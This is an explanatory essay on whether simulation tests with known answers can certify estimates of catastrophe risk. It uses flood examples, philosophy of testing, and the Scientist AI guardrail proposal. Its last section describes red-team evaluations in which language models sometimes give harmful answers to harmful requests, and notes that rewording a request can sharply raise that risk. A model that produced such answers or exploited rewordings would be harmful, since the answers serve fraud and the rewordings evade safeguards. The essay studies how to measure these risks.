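# Can tests with known answers certify estimates of real-world catastrophe risk?

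## What a known-ground-truth test is and what it is asked to show

An estimate of catastrophe risk is the probability that a rare and very harmful event will happen within a stated period, such as a dam failure or a nuclear plant meltdown within the next year. An estimator is a procedure that takes in data and returns either a probability or a quantile, the level that outcomes exceed with a stated probability. It can be a formula that an engineer fits to a century of flood records, or an AI model that takes a description of a situation.

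A known-ground-truth test checks an estimator on simulated data. The tester writes the program that generates the data, and so can know the true probability of any event in that "test world". The estimator receives only the data. The tester then measures its error directly by comparing its answer with the true probability, which nobody can do for a real catastrophe. People disagree about how far success in test worlds justifies relying on the same estimator's number for a real catastrophe.

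### Why outcomes cannot score the estimate

A single outcome can prove a probability wrong only if the forecaster said 0 or 100 per cent. *Radar Maxima* (2025), by the developers of a rainfall forecasting system, explains that when an event with a low forecast probability occurs, the system is less likely to be good but may still be good, and that when the event does not occur, the system may look better than it is by luck. Weather forecasters therefore collect many forecasts and check calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 5 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 5 per cent, the forecasts are calibrated at that level.

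The rarer an event is, the fewer cases there are to test forecasts against. *Radar Maxima* used data from December 2010 to December 2023 for training and checked the forecasts against 2024. Even with the whole year pooled, the check had limited power for rain above 5 mm per hour, and less for heavier rain. Scoring only the extreme days does not help. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) warns that the usual scores can behave unexpectedly when forecasters adapt them to focus on extremes. One reason is that scoring forecasts only on the days when disaster struck rewards whoever predicts disaster every day.

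Estimates of catastrophe risk are much harder to check against the record. Suppose two estimators disagree tenfold about an event, one giving a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year and the other 1 in 1,000. If a century passes without the event, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09, because the chance of such a century was 99.0 per cent under the lower estimate and 90.5 per cent under the higher one. Rejecting the figure of 1 in 1,000 at the conventional 5 per cent level takes about 3,000 years without an event. Measuring a true rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20 per cent takes about 25 occurrences, or 250,000 years, and the process would have to stay the same throughout.

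### One test, step by step

Statisticians often test methods on invented data, in what they call simulation studies. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, found at least one simulation study in 199 of the 264 research articles in one year's volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. They recommend deciding five things in advance: the aims, the process that generates the data, the quantity to estimate, the methods to test and the measures of performance. A small example of flood risk illustrates these choices.

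The tester first chooses how the simulated world works. Suppose the highest water level of each year, in metres above normal, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, independently from year to year. The chance that a year's level exceeds *x* is then exp(−*x*). The tester places a flood wall at 9.21 metres, so the true chance that the water exceeds it in a given year is exp(−9.21), or 1 in 10,000. Here the probability follows directly from the settings, but in more complicated worlds no single setting equals the probability of interest. The tutorial *Monte Carlo Integration in Simple and Complex Simulation Designs* (2024) covers such cases, in which the researcher has to compute the true value that the chosen process implies. One way is to simulate a very large number of years. A hundred million would be enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 1 per cent.

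Next the tester generates a record of 100 years and gives it to the estimator without the truth. One common pitfall, according to Morris and colleagues, is failing to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. About 99 records in 100 contain no flood over the wall, and the highest level in a typical record is around 5 metres. The estimator therefore has to extrapolate into the tail of the distribution, where the rarest outcomes lie, and give a probability for a level higher than any in its data.

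Suppose the estimator is the natural formula for an exponential world, exp(−9.21/*m*), where *m* is the average level in the record. The tester repeats the exercise on thousands of fresh records and scores the estimates. One score is bias, the gap between the average estimate and the truth. The average estimate is 1.35 in 10,000, about a third too high. The scatter is larger than the bias. Roughly two thirds of the estimates fall between 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 4,300, even though the formula has the right shape for this world.

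Another score is coverage, the share of the estimator's stated intervals that contain the true value. For a record with an average of exactly 1 metre, the standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 66,000 to 1 in 1,800. That is very wide, but over many records 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true value, 1 in 10,000. The scores are also uncertain, because they are estimated from a finite number of runs. With 1,000 simulated records, the standard error of the coverage is 0.7 percentage points. Morris and colleagues complain that few published studies acknowledge this uncertainty.

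The estimator passes if its error stays within a limit that the tester set beforehand, so a pass means little to a reader who doesn't know the limit. This formula passes if the average estimate must be within a factor of two of the truth and coverage must be between 93 and 97 per cent, but it would fail on the same data if nearly every estimate had to be within a factor of two.

### Three claims a pass might support

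The most modest conclusion is that the procedure computes what its designers built it to compute (the computation claim). Simulation supports this claim well. Morris and colleagues put checking algebra and code first in their list of uses for simulation, and they cite a published case in which correcting a single line of code completely changed the results. If someone had coded the flood formula to use the median level of the record instead of the average, a typical estimate would have been near 1 in 590,000, and the mistake would have shown up immediately in the scores.

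The broader tested-worlds claim is that the estimator works across the whole class of worlds from which the tester drew. How strongly a pass supports this claim depends on the number and variety of worlds tested. Suppose the yearly levels keep their mean of 1 metre but follow a distribution with a heavier tail, so that the chance of exceeding *x* is (1 + *x*/4) to the power −5. The wall must now be 21.2 metres high to keep the true risk at 1 in 10,000. Given a record that averages 1 metre, the exponential formula puts the risk of a flood over that wall at about 1 in 1.7 billion. The error comes from misspecification, which means that the true process is not among those the estimator's model allows. The code is unchanged and has no bug.

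Differences between worlds matter in less contrived settings too. *Exploring Consequences of Simulation Design for Apparent Performance of Statistical Methods* (2020) compared five ways of generating data for testing methods that pool the results of several studies. Conclusions about bias or coverage often depended on which of the five was used, so a tester who used only one could have reached a conclusion that a tester using another would fail to reproduce. The main exception was the coverage of one interval. Another design choice, how sample sizes varied between studies, made almost no difference.

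Testers can strengthen the tested-worlds claim by varying several features of the world together, as Morris and colleagues suggest, and by including settings extreme enough to make the method fail. Morris and colleagues also describe checking how far the results extend by using them to predict how the estimator will perform under an untried combination of settings, then running that combination. Successful predictions are some evidence about how the estimator performs in worlds the tester never built, at least those between or near the ones tried.

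The real-world claim is that the estimator's number for the actual catastrophe is close to the truth. Certifying the estimator means justifying reliance on that number within a stated error. Passing the test can justify that reliance only if there is also reason to believe that the real process belongs to the tested class or resembles it in the ways that matter. The test cannot provide that reason, because the tester chose the test worlds. That reason has to come from real data or from knowledge of the mechanism, the causal process that produces the event.

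In ordinary statistical practice, that support is often thin. Of 100 simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 97 generated data from a mathematical model, and 69 of those took none of the model's settings from real data. The most careful one drew its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses. Morris and colleagues caution that without a broad range of motivating data, a tester may fail to convince readers that a method is fit for general use. Medical statisticians have thousands of past analyses to draw on, but nobody has thousands of past catastrophes of the relevant kind. Few people dispute that a pass supports the computation claim, and most would accept the tested-worlds claim if the tests were varied enough. The disagreement is about whether a pass also supports a claim about the real world.

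### The case of Scientist AI

This step is unusually easy to see in one AI proposal, because its designers have written down exactly what their estimator should approximate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it and plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. One intended use is as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, the Predictor would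 estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability crossed a threshold. For the gravest harms, the Predictor would be an estimator of catastrophe risk in the sense above.

Its target is a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, a set of weights assigned to possible theories before any data come in. The prior in the 2025 proposal favours simplicity, and a theory's weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. One then multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability of the data under that theory, and rescales the results to get the posterior. To answer a question, one averages the theories' answers using the posterior weights.

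Two invented theories show how this works for a rare harm. Theory A puts the chance of harm from some action at 1 in a million, and theory B puts it at 1 in 100. B takes ten more bits to state, so if each bit halves a theory's prior weight, B starts with 1/1,024 of A's weight. If the data are ten times as probable under B as under A, B's posterior weight is about 1 per cent. The averaged probability of harm is then roughly 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from B, despite B's small weight.

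Now suppose B is true. The real chance of harm is then 1 in 100, and the posterior's answer is a hundred times too low, even though the calculation is correct and the list included B. The data were too few to overcome the prior. If the list had omitted B, the model would have been misspecified and the answer would have been 1 in a million. An estimator can therefore reproduce the posterior perfectly and still be far from the truth.

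Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into the notation of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They write *P*\* for the unknown true distribution, *P*₀ for the prior, *P*ₙ for the posterior after *n* observations and *Q* for the trained Predictor. They train *Q* towards *P*ₙ and state their safety guarantee relative to *P*ₙ. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a "dangerous" Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm under *P*ₙ by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing no predictions. If *P*ₙ gives a real hazard almost no weight, a Predictor that matches *P*ₙ exactly will let the hazardous action through and still not count as dangerous.

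The paper is candid about this. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. They leave open whether it adequately recognises the relevant hazards, and they place harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power outside the guarantee. (A Bayesian bound on harm that Bengio and other co-authors published in 2024 does concern the true theory, under assumptions of its own.)

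The 2026 paper connects the posterior to the truth through a set of requirements. The prior must include at least one correct model. The paper defends this assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. That is a reasonable answer to misspecification in the strict sense, but it does not help with theory B in the example, which was on the list and had too little weight. The data must also become more and more informative about the true causal structure as they accumulate. This condition applies to the long run and gives no figure for any particular finite dataset.

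Another requirement is that every future event share its causal mechanism with something in the past. This is easy to accept for floods. It is much harder to justify for a catastrophe caused by a kind of AI system that nobody has yet built, because one would have to argue that the mechanism has already operated in a milder form somewhere in the data. The catastrophe's own record helps little, since a century without the event is only weak evidence for a probability of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000, whether one is doing a Bayesian update or scoring forecasts.

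A known-ground-truth test can examine both links in a small enough test world. The tester knows *P*\* by construction and, with a short list of theories, can compute *P*ₙ exactly, so the tester can measure the distance from *Q* to *P*ₙ separately from the distance from *P*ₙ to *P*\*. The distance from *Q* to *P*ₙ bears on the computation claim. In principle, more computing power can shrink it without any new observation of the world, and the 2025 proposal would train the Predictor's inference component largely on synthetic data from the system's own world model. The distance from *P*ₙ to *P*\* is the one that matters for the real-world claim, and nobody can measure it directly outside the test world.

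A theorem by Bengio and colleagues assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the posterior about equally well. Researchers could test this assumption by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the assumption, but Bengio and colleagues write that finding none could not certify it without a structural argument or properly calibrated sampling.

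## The view that tests can refute an estimator but never validate it

Bengio and colleagues' caution about a fruitless search for dangerous Predictors reflects an older and more general view of testing. The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) put it bluntly in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, writing that groundwater models embody scientific hypotheses and so "cannot be proven or validated, but only tested and invalidated". The claim was contested then and still is. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists and modellers thought validation essential, some thought it impossible and others thought models could only be invalidated.

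For catastrophe risk, the sceptical case has three steps. Nobody knows the mechanisms of an unprecedented catastrophe, so nobody can build them into a test world. A tester who chooses test worlds anyway must assume what the real world is like, which is what the test was meant to check. And the tester cannot rely on an estimator's general record because, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, success on some problems does not imply success on others.

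### Hume and Popper

The problem of induction underlies all three steps. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Bread has nourished people before, but that experience covers only the loaves they ate. Logic cannot justify the expectation, because one can imagine without contradiction that nature will change its course, and neither can experience, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. Likewise, a thousand good answers in known-ground-truth tests cover only the test worlds. Expecting a good answer in the real world requires assuming that it resembles the test worlds, and passing more tests cannot justify that assumption.

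The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and looked for a way to do science without induction. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, but a single black one contradicts it. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", meaning only that it has held up so far. He denied that survival makes a theory even probable, because a rule for turning passed tests into probabilities would itself need inductive support, which would need further support, without end.

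Many claims about estimators have the same form as the claim about swans. Suppose a developer claims that an estimator's average error is less than twofold in every world of some class. If the average error is tenfold in one of those worlds, the claim is false, but passing tests can't prove it true unless the tester has tried every world in the class. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) say in *Ground-water models* that they agree with Popper, though they add that his is not the only opinion.

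### Why models of nature stay open

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, developed this idea for computer models that inform public decisions, such as whether the nuclear waste repository then proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. They start from the claim that one can demonstrate the truth of a proposition only in a closed system, where every component has been established independently and is known to be correct. Mathematics meets this condition because its symbols have fixed meanings, but everyday statements do not meet it. For example, someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," but when it rains she is out because her mother has died. Her statement described her intentions truthfully but was incomplete.

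Models of nature are incomplete in several ways. A groundwater model requires a value for how easily water moves through the rock at every point, but hydrologists have measured it at only some. Averaging over large blocks of ground leaves out whatever happens at smaller scales, and modellers seldom know how a value from a small sample relates to the value for a block tens of metres across. The measurements also rest on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks contain evidence that they have not.

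These extra assumptions, or auxiliary hypotheses, make test results hard to interpret. If the model's prediction misses, the fault may lie in its main idea or in one of the auxiliaries. If the prediction matches, two errors may have cancelled out unnoticed, or a different model might have matched just as well. The flood worlds described earlier illustrate this last problem. The water tops the 9.21-metre wall about once in 390 years in the heavier-tailed world and once in 10,000 years in the exponential one. Yet a century of levels from the exponential world typically favours it over its rival by a factor of only about 5. Concluding from a match that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because she is at home revising.

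Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five "post-audits", in which hydrologists checked the forecasts of groundwater models years later. None of the five models had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misconceived the system or had failed to anticipate a change in it. The sample is small, but models of this kind had often reproduced past observations well, and a match with real data is more relevant evidence than a pass in a test world.

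The paper discusses a check similar to the known-ground-truth test. Programmers run a numerical code on a problem simple enough to have an exact mathematical solution. Oreskes and colleagues call this a critical step in developing code, and they take a failure seriously. But agreement between the code and the exact solution "entails nothing about the correspondence of either one to material reality". The check also stops applying once the code goes beyond the range of the exact solution, which is what such codes are written to do. Oreskes and colleagues would therefore call the practice "bench-marking" instead of verification. A test world with a computable probability is also an exactly solved problem, and an estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe is bound to lie outside its range.

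### Mechanisms that nobody knows

A simulation contains only what somebody thought to put into it. Hume argues that Adam, however good his reasoning, could not have inferred from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him. Without experience, Hume says, any effect the mind assigns to a new object is an "entirely arbitrary" invention. By this argument, a tester who programs a wholly new kind of catastrophe has to invent its effects, because there is no experience to infer them from.

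Even familiar systems can contain unknown factors. In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes gives the example of a card game, which looks like a perfect closed system because everyone knows which cards are in the deck. But the odds hold only if nobody cheats. An estimator of poker odds could pass every test on simulated deals and still be wrong about a rigged game. Oreskes adds that a model may have good data and well-tested equations and still lack an important parameter that nobody has recognised yet. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because each new factor brings uncertain measurements and links to other factors. The closer a model comes to the full system, the harder it is to find out whether it represents that system faithfully, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox.

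AI developers face a practical form of this problem. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners who valued synthetic data partly because it let them simulate rare scenarios, but who found it very hard to validate for much the same reason. Most checked it by eye, and for some tasks they had no real data to compare it with.

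The argument from unknown mechanisms is much stronger for some catastrophes than for others. A flood over a high wall may be larger than any before it, but hydrologists know how rain turns into high water and can simulate it. A tester also doesn't have to guess the exact mechanism. The tester would only need to draw test worlds from a class wide enough to include the real process, though someone would still have to argue that the class is that wide.

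### Assumptions that come in with the test world

According to the sceptics, choosing that class already involves assumptions about the real world. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes simulation as the kind of synthetic data that relies entirely on background knowledge and assumptions about the truth. In one of its examples, a developer who simulates the résumés of successful female hires has to assume what such résumés look like, and that the same backgrounds will predict success for other women. If a hiring tool then does well on the simulated résumés, its results fit the developer's assumptions, but only real hires can show whether those assumptions were right.

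Researchers have argued this point at length in causal inference, the field that estimates what an intervention, such as a drug, would change. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so the field relies heavily on invented, or synthetic, data. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 91 papers that evaluated a causal method. Of these, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those 74 used nothing else.

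Gentzel and colleagues make four objections to relying on synthetic data. First, the data tend to match what the researcher already believes, a problem they call unquestioned assumptions. For example, someone whose algorithm outputs a certain kind of graph will be inclined to generate data from that kind of graph. Second, a generator can include only influences that researchers know about, so it leaves out the "unknown unknowns" almost by definition. Even a hidden variable that the researcher adds is the researcher's own creation. Third, each group generates its data differently, which makes studies hard to compare. Fourth, the designers of an algorithm usually design its test as well, and they have an enormous range of settings to choose from.

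Most of these problems have remedies. Shared benchmarks would make studies comparable, an outside tester could fix the settings in advance, and testers can vary any assumption they are aware of. Unknown influences are the exception, because a tester cannot deliberately vary a factor that nobody has thought of.

Gentzel and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by running experiments on three real software systems, including the database Postgres. A researcher can rerun the same task on such systems under different settings and so observe the true effect of each setting. The team fitted a causal model to each system, generated synthetic data from it, and scored the same three algorithms on the real and the synthetic data. Some rankings agreed, such as those for the networking system, but those for Postgres differed substantially. The synthetic rankings also depended on which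 algorithm had fitted the model. Three systems are a small sample, but these synthetic data were more likely than most to resemble the real data because they came from models of the systems themselves.

A more elaborate generator can go wrong in the same way. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) examined RealCause, a program that learns from a real dataset and then produces similar data with a treatment effect that the user specifies. Its developers had reported an error of 0.17 in the average effect on a standard benchmark, where the true effect was 4.02. When Poinsot and colleagues tried 100 versions of the benchmark data, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45, and the ranking of methods was unstable. They defend synthetic experiments as essential but accept the objections about researchers' bias and unknown unknowns.

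In a different paper also titled *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, the result of choices about what to measure, which categories to use and whose judgement to trust. Most of their evidence concerns real data. One model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types was 74 per cent accurate. After researchers merged the types into five, a newly trained model was 92 per cent accurate, and nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the labels are for. In another case, undocumented processing had made a public collection of MRI scans artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47 per cent on new scans.

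The thesis needs some adjustment to fit a test world, where the true probability does not depend on anyone's interpretation, but the tester does construct the process and define the event. For those choices, Högberg and colleagues usefully advise building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. They also describe reliability as "situated", meaning that it holds in a particular context. For an estimator that has passed in test worlds, this amounts to the tested-worlds claim.

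A defender might accept all this and still reply that an estimator that has passed many tests in very different worlds has shown some general skill. Sceptics answer with the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s that all methods do equally well on average when every possible world gets equal weight. If equal weights are reasonable, success in the tested worlds implies nothing about the others.

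### The strongest version and its concessions

The sceptical view is right that tests cannot prove an estimate correct, but this is true of tests on any data, real or invented, so it is a weak objection to test worlds in particular. A sceptic who relies on Hume's argument alone has no reason to prefer an estimate based on a thousand years of flood records to one based on none. Yet Hume himself remarks that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience.

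The claim that tests can refute an estimator is weaker than it sounds. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, admits that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always blame the experiment. His solution was a rule of method that forbids such excuses. Developers of estimators can object that the test world was unrealistic, and sometimes the objection is a good one. The exponential flood formula fails badly in the heavier-tailed world, but that is no argument against using it on a river whose levels are exponential. If nobody can tell whether a test world resembles reality, both failures and passes in it are weaker evidence about how the estimator performs in reality. A failure is most damaging when the developer had claimed the estimator would work in that class of worlds, or when the test world satisfies the estimator's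 assumptions, as when a coding error spoils the flood formula in an exponential world.

Oreskes and colleagues hold a milder position than Popper's. They accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and that more numerous and more varied matches make its basic conception more likely to be sound. They even recommend testing a model in settings far from its intended use, which some waste-repository modellers had dismissed as a waste of resources. Konikow and Bredehoeft also conceded that checking old predictions after a few years is useful, as Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. Part of their quarrel was about vocabulary. The US Geological Survey's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) told staff to adopt their terms but noted that new wording does not change how much confidence a model deserves.

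The strongest version of the sceptical view is that evidence can confirm a model by degrees, but passing a known-ground-truth test cannot make it more probable that the real process belongs to the tested class. The evidence that Oreskes and colleagues count in a model's favour comes from laboratory tests, field tests and natural analogues, which are all observations of nature. A known-ground-truth test involves no new observation of nature. This argument does not depend on Hume's general doubt about induction or on the no-free-lunch theorems.

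On this view, passes still have some value. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the real process belongs to the tested class. Before any tests, they give the estimator a 50 per cent chance of being accurate if the process is in the class and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, or 22 per cent overall. If passes make accuracy within the class practically certain but reveal nothing about accuracy outside it, the overall figure rises to 37 per cent. Further passes of the same kind cannot raise it any higher.

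Gentzel and colleagues also value synthetic data as "a first step in evaluation" that helps diagnose specific faults under controlled conditions, and they want researchers to use real data alongside it. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on software that monitors patients at home, similarly says that simulation is good for checking a system's design and finding the ways it fails, but is not evidence of how the system will perform with real patients.

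How much confidence a pass can justify depends on the catastrophe. For river floods, long records and known physics might raise the 30 per cent in the example to 90, and passes could then justify a good deal of confidence. For a catastrophe whose mechanism nobody has seen, the sceptic objects that people have very little evidence on which to base that figure.

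## The view that tests are necessary checks and real evidence

Defenders of known-ground-truth tests argue first that a failure counts against an estimator. Suppose an estimator's answers are ten times too low in a test world that its developer said it could handle. The real world usually has patchier data and a messier mechanism, so it is hard to see why the estimator would do better there. Sometimes there is a good reason, as when the exponential flood formula is used on a river whose levels are exponentially distributed. But because the formula failed in the heavier-tailed world, anyone who wants to use it needs evidence that the river's tail is exponential, and a century of levels provides only weak evidence of that.

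Engineers need a risk estimate to choose the height of a wall, and AI companies need one to decide whether to release a model, even if the estimator hasn't been tested. Without tests, they would have to pick an estimator by its reputation or by how plausible its method sounds. The coding slip described earlier, using the median level instead of the average, makes a typical flood estimate about 60 times too low, and watching a real river would not reveal the mistake within a human lifetime.

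Most sceptics accept that failures matter, so the dispute is mainly about what a pass is worth.

### When a pass counts as evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test. To pass, the hypothesis must agree with the data, and the agreement would very probably have been worse if the hypothesis were false. Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim. The term comes from Popper, and like him, Mayo does not use passed tests to assign a probability to a hypothesis, but she does count a severe pass as evidence for it.

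A flood example shows why the severity of a test matters. Suppose someone claims that an estimator, given a century of flood levels, can put the risk of a 1-in-10,000-year flood within a factor of ten of the truth, even when the tail is heavier than exponential. Suppose also that the claim is false, because the estimator just uses the exponential formula. In an easy test, the tester simulates the heavier-tailed world and asks for the yearly chance that the water exceeds 2.34 metres. The true answer is 10 per cent, and for a record that averages 1 metre, the formula gives 9.6 per cent. About 97 records in 100 lead to an answer within a factor of two of the truth, so the test has only about a 3 per cent chance of exposing the formula, and a pass is almost no evidence for the claim.

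In a hard test, the tester uses the same world and records but asks about 21.2 metres, the true 1-in-10,000 level. The formula's typical answer is 1 in 1.7 billion, so it fails on practically every record. An estimator that passes this test cannot be the exponential formula or anything that behaves like it. The error grows quickly between the two levels. For a true risk of 1 in 100, the formula's answer is about four times too low, and for 1 in 1,000 it is about 150 times too low.

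A long run of successes can therefore provide very little evidence. Mayo writes that good performance is necessary but not sufficient for severity, because it matters only to the extent that it reflects the method's ability to detect the error in question. Passing a thousand tests on 1-in-10-year floods would leave the claim about 1-in-10,000-year floods almost untested.

Severity also depends on how the developer arrived at the result. Suppose a poor estimator has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. A developer who tries 20 independent tests has an 88 per cent chance of at least one pass, and can publish only that one. Mayo calls such practices "biasing selection effects". Developers can guard against them by choosing the test worlds and the limit in advance. Organisers can also hide the true answers until entrants have submitted theirs, as some forecasting contests do.

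Beating a weak rival is not a severe test either. In Mayo's example, a single white swan fits the hypothesis that 90 per cent of swans are white infinitely better than the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it does very little to rule out 30 or 60 per cent. Similarly, an estimator can be a thousand times more efficient than plain sampling and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

Sceptics can reply that an estimator might pass any number of tests and still fail because of some unknown feature of the real world. *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* (Mayo 2010) answers a similar argument from the philosopher Alan Chalmers. The argument relies on an unknown rival hypothesis, which Mayo calls "rigged" because it is defined to agree with any result that favours the original one. Anyone can invent such a rival to any hypothesis, so the argument would count equally against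 true and false hypotheses. Mayo adds that scientists do generalise successfully beyond their data. For example, well-designed studies of how intense radiation affects blood vessels support a conclusion about anyone with a similar exposure, because researchers can check whether the exposure is similar.

This is a good answer to blanket doubt, but Mayo holds that passing tests supports only the parts of a theory that the tests have probed. Observations of starlight during an eclipse supported Einstein's law of gravity but not the whole of general relativity, because rival theories predicted the same law. Likewise, tests in simulated worlds with many different tails can support a claim about rivers with different tails. But if rain causes every simulated flood, the tests don't show whether the estimator can handle a flood caused by a dam collapsing upstream.

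### Checking a Bayesian calculation

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard test for Bayesian estimators. The test's strengths and blind spots are easy to work out. It is useful because computers can rarely calculate a posterior exactly, so they usually produce random draws from an approximation, and there is no exact answer to compare the draws with.

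The flood example shows how the test works. Suppose the unknown parameter is the river's average yearly level.

1. The tester draws an average from the prior, say 1.3 metres.
2. The tester simulates a century of levels from a river with that average.
3. The algorithm receives the record, but not the average, and returns 99 draws from its posterior for the average.
4. The tester counts how many of the 99 draws are below 1.3. This count, the rank of the true value, can be anything from 0 to 99.
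5. The tester repeats all this, say 1,000 times with a new average each time, and plots the ranks.

If the algorithm is correct, the true average is equally likely to take any rank among the algorithm's 99 draws, because all 100 values come from the same posterior. The tester drew the true average from the prior and then generated the record from it, so given the record, the true average is a random draw from the posterior. If the tester sorts the 1,000 ranks into 20 equal bins, each should hold about 50, give or take 7.

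The shape of the plot helps diagnose errors. If the algorithm's posterior is only half as wide as it should be, the true value too often falls above or below most of the draws, and the lowest and highest bins hold about 200 ranks each. If the posterior is too wide, the ranks bunch in the middle. If the algorithm's draws are systematically too high, the ranks pile up at the low end. The test can catch coding mistakes, poor approximations and algorithms that fail to explore part of the posterior. Developers of a system like Scientist AI could use it to look for differences between the Predictor *Q* and the posterior *P*ₙ without calculating *P*ₙ.

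The test cannot check the prior, because the prior generates the test worlds. In the Scientist AI example, theory B put the chance of harm at 1 in 100 and started with 1/1,024 of theory A's weight. A tester who follows the steps above will make B the true theory in about one run in a thousand. Among the runs in which the correct posterior gives B a weight of 1 per cent, B will be true 1 per cent of the time, so a correct algorithm passes. But if B is true of the real world, the algorithm's answer with that posterior weight is a hundred times too low, and further runs will never reveal the error.

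That example also shows a weakness in tests of the calculation itself. In 1,000 runs, B governs the simulated world only about once, so the test will probably miss a bug that affects only such worlds. For catastrophe risk, those worlds may matter most. Testers can address this by giving B more weight in both the simulation and the calculation, which checks the code in B's worlds without committing anyone to the new weight.

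An algorithm can even pass by ignoring the data. If it returns 99 draws from the prior, the true value is also a draw from that prior, so its rank is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. In Mayo's terms, uniform ranks have no severity against this error. The tester can catch it by also ranking how well each value fits the simulated record, since the true value will usually fit much better than random draws from the prior.

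### Rare outputs of language models

Simulation-based calibration involves no observation of nature, so the main sceptical argument still applies to it. That argument is weaker when the system under study is a computer program. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally with some randomness, so the same request may produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer. Researchers can run the actual model as many times as their computing budget allows and count the harmful answers, without having to argue that a test world resembles it.

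Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain people's bank details. They put each request to five openly available models 10,000 times, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

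The team then tried to recover the same probabilities from far fewer runs with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy and corrected for the alteration. For example, if the original gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the copy gives it with probability 1 in 5, each appearance in the copy's output counts as 1/2,000 of an appearance. In 500 runs the copy gives the answer about 100 times, which counts as 0.05 appearances, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. If the original model were run 500 times, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the answer never appeared.

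The estimates generally matched the brute-force figures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. That is a real success, but the brute-force figures themselves become unreliable at about that probability. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 runs. Even a measured rate of 10 in 10,000 has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

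Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request for which brute force had found no harmful answers. The method still produces estimates for such rare cases. For one request, it estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 runs. One of 25 rewordings of the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, so even an accurate probability for one wording can be a poor guide to the probability for another.

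The team therefore estimated the risk for thousands of rewordings. They used 30 per cent of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have been in both groups. The result is good evidence about new wordings but much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

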